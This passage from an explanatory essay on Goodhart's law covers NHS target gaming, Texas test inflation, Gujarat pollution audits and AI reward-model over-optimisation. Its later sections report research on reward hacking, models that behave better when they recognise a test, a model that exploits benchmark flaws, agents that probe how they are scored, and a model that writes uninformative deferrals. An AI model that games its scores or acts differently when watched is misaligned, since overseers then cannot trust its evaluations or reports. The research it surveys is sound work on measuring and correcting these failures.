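For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser when the goal has extreme values too. In one such example, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million, and when the goal has a thicker tail than the error, a very high score is strong evidence of success on the goal. A manager can estimate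 a correlation from ordinary data, but extreme errors may not show up until people go looking for them.

Thick tails can also come from the system itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the highest score on the true goal was 56,539, while the version with the highest measured score got only 986 on the true goal. This is a toy model, but it shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the version with the highest measured score will do well on the true goal.

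All of this except the simulation assumes that the error has nothing to do with the goal. That is generous, since the clinics with the worst care may have the most to hide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the assumption. In the normal case little changes. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, a clinic that scores far above average, by m, should truly be about

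m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

above it. As long as the goal varies more than the error, this fraction is positive. It also doesn't depend on m, so a measure that helps at moderate pressure still helps at high pressure.

When errors have thick tails, how they are linked to the goal matters greatly. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the units that serve the goal worst tend to have the largest errors. Selecting higher scores then drives the goal to its minimum, whereas independent errors would only return it to the average. For a high cut-off m, the expected goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b here measures how fast large errors become rarer. Doubling the cut-off reduces the expected goal to a quarter if b = 3 and to an eighth if b = 4. The reduction is greater with b = 4, even though large errors are rarer, because an error of a given size then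 comes only from even worse units. An authority therefore needs to know which units make the large errors as well as how common those errors are.

### Pass marks, caps and stopping rules

The simplest limit is a pass mark. A hospital that must treat 95 percent of emergency patients within four hours gains nothing by reaching 99 percent, so its managers have no reason to look for strange ways to get there. But the pressure is then strongest near the mark. At a hospital on 94.9 percent, one more patient may decide whether the chief executive keeps her job, so managers there have the most to gain from a false entry. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this a threshold effect, in which results cluster near the target and units that were doing better have a reason to slip back to it. A unit far below the mark may stop trying.

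A capped bonus pays for each improvement up to a limit, and the last step before the cap is worth no more than any other. This removes the extra reward for results above the cap, which are the most likely to come from error or fraud. It does not prevent distortion below the cap. People who reach the cap early may also stop working or save results for later. For example, a salesperson who reaches it in November may ask a customer to sign in January.

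Under a "good enough" standard, inspectors check that each service is acceptable in several respects and don't rank the services that pass. Nobody then has a reason to sacrifice cleanliness to rank first for speed. But managers can easily end up budgeting only for the minimum, and an excellent service gets no credit for exceeding it.

Someone also has to decide where the mark, cap or standard goes, and last year's result is the obvious starting point. Using it produces the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because a good result raises their next target. Suppose a clinic must treat 100 patients a week but could treat 120, and each year's target is the previous year's result. If it treats 120 now, it has to do so every year, whereas if it treats 101 and adds one more each year, it can beat its target for two decades. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise Soviet factory director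 "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

Bevan and Hood point out that the remedies conflict. Basing each unit's target on its own past performance discourages good units from letting their performance fall to a common target, but it worsens the ratchet effect. Using a single national target removes the ratchet effect but brings back crowding around the target.

Stopping rules limit how far an organisation pursues a measure, rather than how much it rewards good scores. A research funder might use scores to discard the lower-scoring half of applications and then have people read the rest. A hospital might end a drive to shorten stays once readmissions start to rise. The hospital's rule depends on a measure kept out of the targets, and if managers learn that rising readmissions will end the drive, they may start managing readmissions as well. Stopping also gives up real gains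 when pursuing the measure further would still have helped.

### Targets and gaming in English hospitals

England tried pass marks on a national scale. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services) faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

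Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had no star ratings. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting over 12 months for a planned admission, while the other three reported that 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on their lists had waited that long.

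Ambulance services offer an even closer comparison, because the UK countries shared a target of reaching 75 percent of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England built this target into a star rating. The target had existed since 1996, but before the ratings some English trusts reached just 40 percent of these calls in time. By the end of the first year in which it counted as a key target, the worst trust reached close to 70 percent. Because the target predated the ratings, the improvement probably came from making the ratings depend on it.

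Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times, leaving a spike of calls just under eight minutes and a gap just after. In official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey remembered leaving that quickly. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

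Other trusts met their targets honestly but still harmed patients. Some A&E departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which is probably an undercount.

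Ambulance trusts aimed for 75 percent and didn't go much beyond it. Critics alleged that some reached the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns. Earlier research had found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets during the 1990s.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine. No one was checking the data systematically, so their evidence comes from scattered inspections and surveys. It shows that gaming was common but doesn't measure the total harm. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations were gaming. But LSE, Bevan's university, quotes Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the policy of targets and terror brought English waiting times down. Both views can be right, because reducing waiting times is only part of a health service's purpose.

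### Deaths and the four-hour target

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, looked at whether the four-hour A&E target helped patients survive. They studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, the target required 95 percent of visits to end within four hours, down from 98 percent. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours. It received an average of $140 for treating an emergency patient.

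Gruber and colleagues couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because it covered all of England at once and they had no waiting-time data from before it. Instead, they used the crowding of departures just before the four-hour mark, where more than 10 percent of patients left in the last ten minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to waits below 180 and above 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect, and used it to estimate how the waits in between would have been distributed without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for patients in the affected range. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the target, but left before then because of it, left 59 minutes sooner on average.

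Deaths are harder to estimate, because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Moving them to the left of the line would raise the death rate there even if nobody's treatment changed. The researchers calculated the death rate this shift alone should have produced, found that the actual rate was lower, and attributed the difference to the target. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. After a year the reduction was still about 0.3 points, but this was only about 3 percent, mostly because many more patients had died of all causes by then. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the published version, reports the same 21 minutes and 14 percent. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2020) translates the result into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

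Hospitals were also gaming this target. Admissions rose by 12 percent, but the additional patients received little extra care on the wards, and Gruber and colleagues describe many of these admissions as placeholders to avoid a breach. The extra admissions raised costs by about 5 percent. The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, apparently saved lives. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, deaths fell most where waits fell most, and the effect on deaths was about the same on days when full wards made it harder to admit people. The largest gains were among patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, for which speed matters.

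The estimate assumes that staff didn't choose whom to hurry in a way that affects survival. The hurried patients were similar in age to those who would have waited past four hours anyway, and as likely to have come by ambulance. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. The estimate also assumes that the target didn't take care away from patients outside the 180-to-400-minute range. The researchers found that doctors did shift attention from new arrivals to patients about to pass four hours, but only when the new arrivals were likely to have long stays themselves.

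False records seem unlikely to explain the fall in deaths. Gruber and colleagues checked whether the final digits of recorded times were evenly spread, as they should be, and estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of the times. The test would miss careful forgery. But changing a recorded time doesn't affect whether a patient survives, so forgery could produce the fall in deaths only if staff mostly altered the records of healthier patients.

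The study therefore resolves part of Bevan and Hood's doubt about A&E, though for a later period and a different set of penalties. It can't settle the rest, because its data would not show time patients spent in an ambulance outside or a cancelled eye appointment in another department. It also compares hospitals under the target with a hypothetical hospital that has the same staff and computer systems but no four-hour cutoff, which isn't the hospital that would have existed without the policy.

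How much harm gaming a threshold does depends on the easiest way to meet it. In A&E that was often to make a decision about a sick person sooner, whereas in the eye clinic it was to abandon someone the target didn't cover. A spike just below the threshold shows that people are responding to the target, but not whether patients are better off.

IFS drew on this research when the NHS was considering a replacement target in January 2020. By then, performance had dropped to 79.8 percent, far below the pass mark. One proposal was an average waiting time for all patients, which has no threshold for waits to cluster just below. Another was a faster standard for certain severe conditions. IFS warned that the faster standard might leave out patients whose illness is hard to recognise on arrival, and that hospitals might manipulate diagnoses to meet it.

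### Over-optimisation of reward models

AI developers can measure optimisation pressure more precisely than a health department can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's scores for the language model's answers.

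One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the researchers tracked drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed

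R = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how useful the small reward model is at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, while the small model's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

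If the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true score would never have fallen. The decline means that the errors had thicker tails or that something else went wrong, such as the reward model scoring answers unlike any in its training data.

Newer research connects the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as

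√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning starts from a simple fact about luck. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so searching harder pays off slowly. The comparisons also carry information only about answers that appear in them, so M comparisons can't guide a search through vastly more candidates than that. Once K exceeds log M, further drift has nothing left to gain. A developer who wants to double the drift budget has to square the number of comparisons.

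Their experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √log M grows by only 40 percent. The formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best true score, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Because the judge was again a model and the researchers reweighted sampled answers instead of training a new language model, the law still needs testing on the full process with human preferences.

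*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model to score its answers. Where a reward model is used, repeatedly retraining it on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because stating a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an incompetent coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would be unlikely to bring down the grid. They also prove that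 limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The argument depends heavily on the objective staying fixed, and developers do revise objectives when they see them fail. In the 2022 experiments, a larger language model also over-optimised no more than a smaller one at the same amount of drift. But those models only wrote answers to prompts. An agent that can act has many more ways to raise its score, and developers may not be able to revise the objective after a catastrophe.

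### Early stopping, drift penalties and quantilisation

Early stopping means ending training near the point where the true score peaks. It needs a held-back measure that is better than the reward model, usually careful human evaluation, which is too expensive to run at every step. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward model's score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, so that further drift must raise the score by more than the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that this penalty worked much like early stopping. The model stopped drifting sooner but had no better true score for the same amount of drift, although they warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

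A drift penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have thick tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high score with a small penalty and low true quality. Suppose the original model produces a certain nonsense answer once in 500 million tries, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points when ordinary answers get about 1. If the new model gives that answer 1 percent of the time, its average score rises by about 100. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.14, less than that from picking the better of two answers.

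Quantilisation, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, closes this gap. The system takes a base distribution of actions, such as what a person or an untuned model might do, ranks the actions by the measure, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q at 1 percent, the nonsense answer would appear at most once in 5 million tries, however high it scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also analyse this kind of selection, so their rough limits apply, and a measure with a correlation of 0.9 would justify a q of about one half.

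The same bound applies to disastrous actions. If one in a million base actions is disastrous, a system that picks from the top 1 percent takes such an action at most once in 10,000 choices on average, even if every disastrous action scores highly. A system that always takes the top-scoring action could choose a disastrous one every time.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices, so an agent that makes 10,000 choices a day could still cause a disaster a day. A smaller q improves results on the measure but loosens the bound on harm. Quantilisation also makes the system unlikely to do anything that the base would almost never do, which is a serious drawback for a developer who hopes that AI will find cures no human has thought of.

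## Keeping measures hard to anticipate

A cap or a pass mark limits how hard people pursue a measure, but they still know which measure to pursue. Examiners avoid this by publishing the syllabus but hiding the questions, so a student who wants a good mark has to learn most of the subject. Other organisations can likewise keep a measure secret, draw it at random from a known list, or choose it after people have done the work. They can also keep some measures out of rewards altogether.

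### What people know under each arrangement

With a *secret measure*, people know they are being judged but not on what. Organisations often turn to secrecy after people game a published formula. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools raised their places in the U.S. News rankings. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test scores and grades of the rest, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would be less open about its methods. Google also made its search algorithm more opaque after some retailers manipulated its results, though many retailers wanted it to be more open.

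A secret formula becomes less secret over time because people can experiment. A retailer can change one page, see whether its ranking moves, and try again. Staff who know the formula may also leak it. Whoever has the most time and money will probably work it out first, so a secret formula that has been in use for a long time may favour the largest firms.

With a *random choice among known measures*, people know the list and the odds but not the result of the draw. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that if candidates for the civil service couldn't tell which part of a subject the test would cover, they would find "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Bevan and Hood made the same argument about English hospitals in 2004, and accepted that more randomness would mean less transparency. A draw can also decide whose figures an inspector checks, as when factory pollution in Gujarat,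 India, was re-measured without warning.

A fair draw doesn't become easier to predict with experience, so drawing measures at random from a list should work for longer than keeping them secret. The weak point is the list, which, like any set of measures, may leave things out. If the list is short and each measure is easy to game, people can also prepare to game all of them.

A manager can also *choose the measure after the work is done*. Staff then know that anything they neglect may be measured. Courts do something similar when they apply a vague standard instead of a specific rule. Ederer and colleagues cite the legal scholars Scott and Triantis, who argue that vague terms in a contract can give both sides more reason to honour its spirit. But staff will treat past choices as precedents, so if the manager picks sales three years in a row, they will concentrate on sales in the fourth.

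People have no reason to game a *held-back measure*, even if they know all about it, because nothing they want depends on it. It also doesn't improve their behaviour unless someone acts on what it shows. But acting on it makes it less reliable, because once a minister dismisses a manager over it, every other manager has a reason to raise their own score.

### Ederer, Holden and Meyer's two-task model

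Ederer and colleagues ask when an employer should prefer a random choice to a published formula. Suppose a clinic wants its doctors to be both prompt and thorough, and can measure both with some error. Half of the doctors find promptness easier and half find thoroughness easier, but only the doctor knows which kind she is. If e₁ is her effort on the easier task and e₂ her effort on the harder one, the burden on her is

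½(e₁ + λe₂)².

The number λ is at least 1 and shows how much more tiring the harder task is. The clinic values balance. With δ as the extra weight on whichever task gets less effort, her work is worth

(δ × lesser effort + greater effort) / (δ + 1).

If the clinic announces the same rate of pay for both measures, she puts all her effort into the easier task. She will do both only if it pays exactly λ times as much for the harder one. The clinic can't offer that contract only to the doctors who find thoroughness harder, because those who find it easy will ask for the same contract and work only on thoroughness. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with fixed rates can get both kinds of doctor to work on both tasks, even if λ is only slightly above 1.

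Now suppose the clinic tosses a coin after the doctors have done their work. On heads it pays β per unit of promptness and kβ per unit of thoroughness, and on tails the reverse, with k below 1. The doctors know all this in advance. A doctor who worked on only one task will have either a very good year or a very bad one. If she dislikes risk, she can insure herself by evening out her efforts. When she works on both tasks, which requires k to be below 1/λ, her choices satisfy

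e₁ + λe₂ = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k)),

where r is her aversion to risk. The first line gives her total effort, which the coin's effect on her nerves doesn't change. The second gives the imbalance, which shrinks as she becomes more averse to risk or as the two possible formulas become more different.

With λ = 1.25, r = 4, β = 1 and k = 0, she is paid only on the measure the coin picks, and she puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. With a published rate of 0.44 for both measures, she would tire herself just as much but put 0.44 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one. The result depends heavily on her dislike of risk, r. With r = 1 her efforts are 0.32 and 0.10, and with r below about 0.5 she ignores the harder task even under the coin toss.

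The clinic has to compensate her for the added risk. The coin toss adds little risk in this example, because she has nearly balanced her efforts. Measurement error adds more, because her whole bonus now depends on one noisy measure at more than twice the published rate. She therefore bears about two and a half times as much measurement risk. The random scheme is still worth slightly more to the clinic than the best published menu, at 0.046 compared with 0.041, if δ is 3 and the measurement error is small, with a variance of 0.02 and no correlation between the two measures.

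Randomness works best when the difference between the tasks is small, people are strongly averse to risk, and the purpose requires both tasks. It also works better when measurement errors are small or tend to move together, because spreading pay over two measures then does little to reduce risk. The case for randomness is stronger still when the clinic can afford to measure only one task, since announcing which one would leave the other undone.

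A published scheme is better if the clinic knows which task each doctor finds easier, since it can pay her the right premium for the harder one. It is also better if doctors hardly mind risk, or if neglecting one task does too little harm to justify the cost of getting balanced effort. If every doctor finds the two tasks equally tiring, doctors paid equal published rates are already willing to split their effort evenly, so a coin toss only adds risk.

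In this model, choosing the formula after seeing both results can work even better than tossing a coin. The employer will pick the cheaper formula, which gives more weight to the weaker result. Doctors expect this and balance their efforts more closely. Ederer and colleagues find that the employer does at least as well as with a coin, and that the doctors bear less risk.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards opacity because it allows only simple published contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published contract could beat the coin toss, but argue that employees would struggle to understand it. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex incentives chose effort levels further from those that paid best than people facing simple incentives did. Opacity's advantage also depends on how the work produces results. Ederer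 and colleagues say a coin toss would not reduce gaming in a related model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task can only succeed or fail. A manager therefore can't assume that choosing one of several pass-or-fail targets at random will lead employees to balance their effort across tasks.

### State and national test scores in Texas

In the 1990s Texas had two comparable tests, one with high stakes and one with none. Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and scores affected the evaluations and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. A sample of Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carried no rewards or penalties. Trained consultants, rather than classroom teachers, administered it. Each pupil answered only some of its questions, which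 let it cover more of the subject.

The RAND paper *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the two tests using effect sizes, which divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. For comparison, an experiment with small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by an effect size of about 0.25.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. The best case for Texas was fourth-grade maths, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than nationally. TAAS gains over a similar period were still much larger.

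The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and Black fourth-graders in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. At the time, a state official was praising Texas for closing the gap.

Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause but did not establish that it was. Texas wrote new TAAS questions every year and published the old ones, but the new questions closely resembled the old in wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired contractors to coach teachers or pupils. Pupils could not know the answers in advance, but teachers could predict the kind of question, so the test was much easier to anticipate than one would expect of a test rewritten every year.

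Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that scores will naturally rise more on a test that follows the state's own curriculum. The objection is serious because Klein and colleagues had not compared the two tests' content in detail, and Texas pupils may have learned things that TAAS covered and NAEP did not. But a parent who hears that reading has improved will expect the improvement to show up on another reading test. Alignment with the curriculum can explain some of the difference, though it's harder to see why it would make a racial gap shrink on one test and grow on the other.

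Education Next also pointed to another RAND study, by Grissmer and colleagues, which adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and rated Texas highly for its NAEP gains. That study supports a more favourable view of the state's schools, but it doesn't show that the TAAS gains were accurate, because a school system can improve faster than others while scores on its own test overstate the improvement.

The weakest part of the RAND paper is a supplementary study of about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Individual pupils' TAAS maths scores correlated at 0.46 with their scores on another maths test. For school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, while averages on the three other tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. Inflated TAAS scores at some schools could have produced this pattern. But the sample of schools was small and was not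 chosen to represent Texas. TAAS scores in these schools also had almost no linear relationship with poverty, whereas Education Next reported a strong one across all Texas schools.

Toenjes (2005), in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?*, also criticised this part of the paper. Klein and colleagues replied in their 2005 *Response* that they had never generalised from the 20 schools, and that other researchers had also found the statewide difference between TAAS and NAEP. The statewide comparison is the stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on the 20 schools. It makes inflated gains likely but doesn't show how large the inflation was.

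NAEP could not show where the inflation was either, because it produced no scores for individual schools or districts. This also protected NAEP, because no principal could earn a bonus based on a school's NAEP score. Klein and colleagues suggested "audit testing", in which a state periodically gives an outside test to check its own results. Testing every school this way would help the state find those with inflated scores, but it would also give those schools a reason to prepare for the audit. A state could reduce this incentive by auditing a few schools each year and using a large discrepancy between the two tests only as a reason to investigate.

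### Fairness, feedback and arbitrary power

Two doctors whose work is equally valuable may get different bonuses because of a coin toss. Higher average pay can compensate them for the risk in advance, but the one who loses may still feel cheated. A single toss for the whole clinic would help, because colleagues with the same results on both tasks would get the same pay. It would still favour people who did better on the measure drawn. Exam candidates accept similar luck, partly because they know the syllabus and all sit the same paper.

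Hiding a measure also makes it harder to learn from. A teacher who can't see that her class failed the questions on fractions won't know from the test that she should teach fractions again. Ederer and colleagues cite a model by Philippe Jehiel in which an employer may gain by not telling staff how important each task is, but staff then adapt their work less well. Publishing the questions and results afterwards restores some feedback, but when Texas published its questions, they probably became practice material. A testing agency that publishes old questions has to change the form of the new ones as well as the details, which is expensive and makes scores harder to compare between years.

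A manager who can choose the measure afterwards could pick whichever one favours a friend or hurts a critic, and could easily defend the choice. In the model, staff expect the employer to choose the cheaper formula, and their salaries make up for it. Real employees have to trust that the salary is generous enough and that saving money is the manager's only motive. A public draw removes the manager's choice, which is a good reason to prefer it even though choosing afterwards does slightly better in the model.

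Secret formulas raise the same problem, but a draw can't solve it. A retailer whose search ranking drops cannot tell whether Google caught it manipulating results, made a mistake or favoured a competitor. An outside auditor with access to the formula could check which of these happened without publishing the formula. The retailer would then have to trust the auditor instead of Google, but the auditor could be someone who doesn't profit from the ranking.

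### Private tests and AI models that recognise them

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, where people discuss and repost test questions. A common remedy is a private test set, whose questions the evaluator never publishes.

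A private test still becomes less reliable if developers use its scores to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have an even chance of answering any question correctly, and each takes the same 500-question test. If their errors are independent, luck will typically move a score by about 2 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 54 percent on average. The winner then looks about 4 points better than it is, even though none of the versions has seen the questions before. To prevent this, the developer has to choose the winner on other questions and use the private set only once, at the end. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training on close imitations, much as Texas schools apparently did.

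Random rewards also need a different justification for AI. In the two-task model, the coin toss works because people dislike risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so tossing a coin between two scores has roughly the same effect on training as rewarding their average. A developer who wants balance could instead reward the weaker of the two results, much as the employer chooses the cheaper formula afterwards.

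A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given one test prompt and one real-use prompt, could pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time from the internal activity of any of six models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one case an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

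*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well in a safety test because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The results can therefore make the model look better or worse than it is.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' remarks about being tested had only a limited effect on what they did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the evaluation was about.

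Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the evaluation's objective made a large one, and a correct objective moved success rates in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This fits the four arrangements for hiding a measure, since knowing that you are being evaluated is much less useful than knowing what is being measured.

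A newer model may be more sensitive to the warning itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to include a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

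Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other tasks with planted shortcuts, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. A developer who looked only at the planted shortcuts would have overestimated the model's honesty. Agents may also try to find out how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that this was the main aim of the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

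Making tests more realistic should help, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences from real use. Hsu and Arnesen's team at OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly. Data from real use can serve as an independent check, as NAEP did in Texas, provided that developers don't train on the results or reward models for them. But it is a poor way to look for rare and serious failures, because they appear in the data only after they have happened to someone.

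## Separating those who measure from those who are measured

Hiding the questions does little good if the examiner wants the candidate to pass, or if the people being judged enter the figures themselves, as they did at Phoenix. Outsiders can do the measuring instead, but many inspectors, auditors and raters have a financial reason not to report bad results, because the organisations they assess pay them.

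### How organisations influence their own scores

An organisation that chooses its assessor can look for a lenient one. Assessors know that strict ones lose customers, so the organisation doesn't have to ask for a false report. An organisation that pays its assessor can hold back the fee until it likes the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment. That removes the threat of an unpaid bill, but a company that dislikes its rating can still take its next bond elsewhere.

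*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how conflicts of interest affect credit ratings. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency that investors pay with one that the rated companies pay, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

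Assessors also depend on what the organisation shows them. A factory that knows the inspection date can run its filters only on that day. An organisation that can dismiss assessors or take away their access has power over them even if it never does either.

Those who are measured can also exert influence less obviously, by interpreting the rule. If a bank's policy tells staff to refer unclear cases to a reviewer, the staff decide what counts as unclear and how much to explain. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave a language model a written policy and had it decide invented banking cases. When the model deferred a case, it was supposed to tell a human reviewer what was missing and why that mattered. In 27 percent of its deferrals, it wrote too little to be useful, for example that the case was complex and needed further review.

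The researchers then added fixed rules that were applied without any interpretation by the model. One automatically declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9. The rules decided about a third of the cases, and the share of empty deferrals fell to 7 percent. The model's own deferrals did not become more informative, since about 41 percent of them were still empty. The automatic deferrals all counted as perfect because their template contained exactly what the scoring required. The experiment supports taking clear-cut decisions away from whoever would otherwise interpret the rule, but it used a single family of models and no real cases.

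### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, has required highly polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

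Working with the board, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

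The researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the board. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-measurements showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

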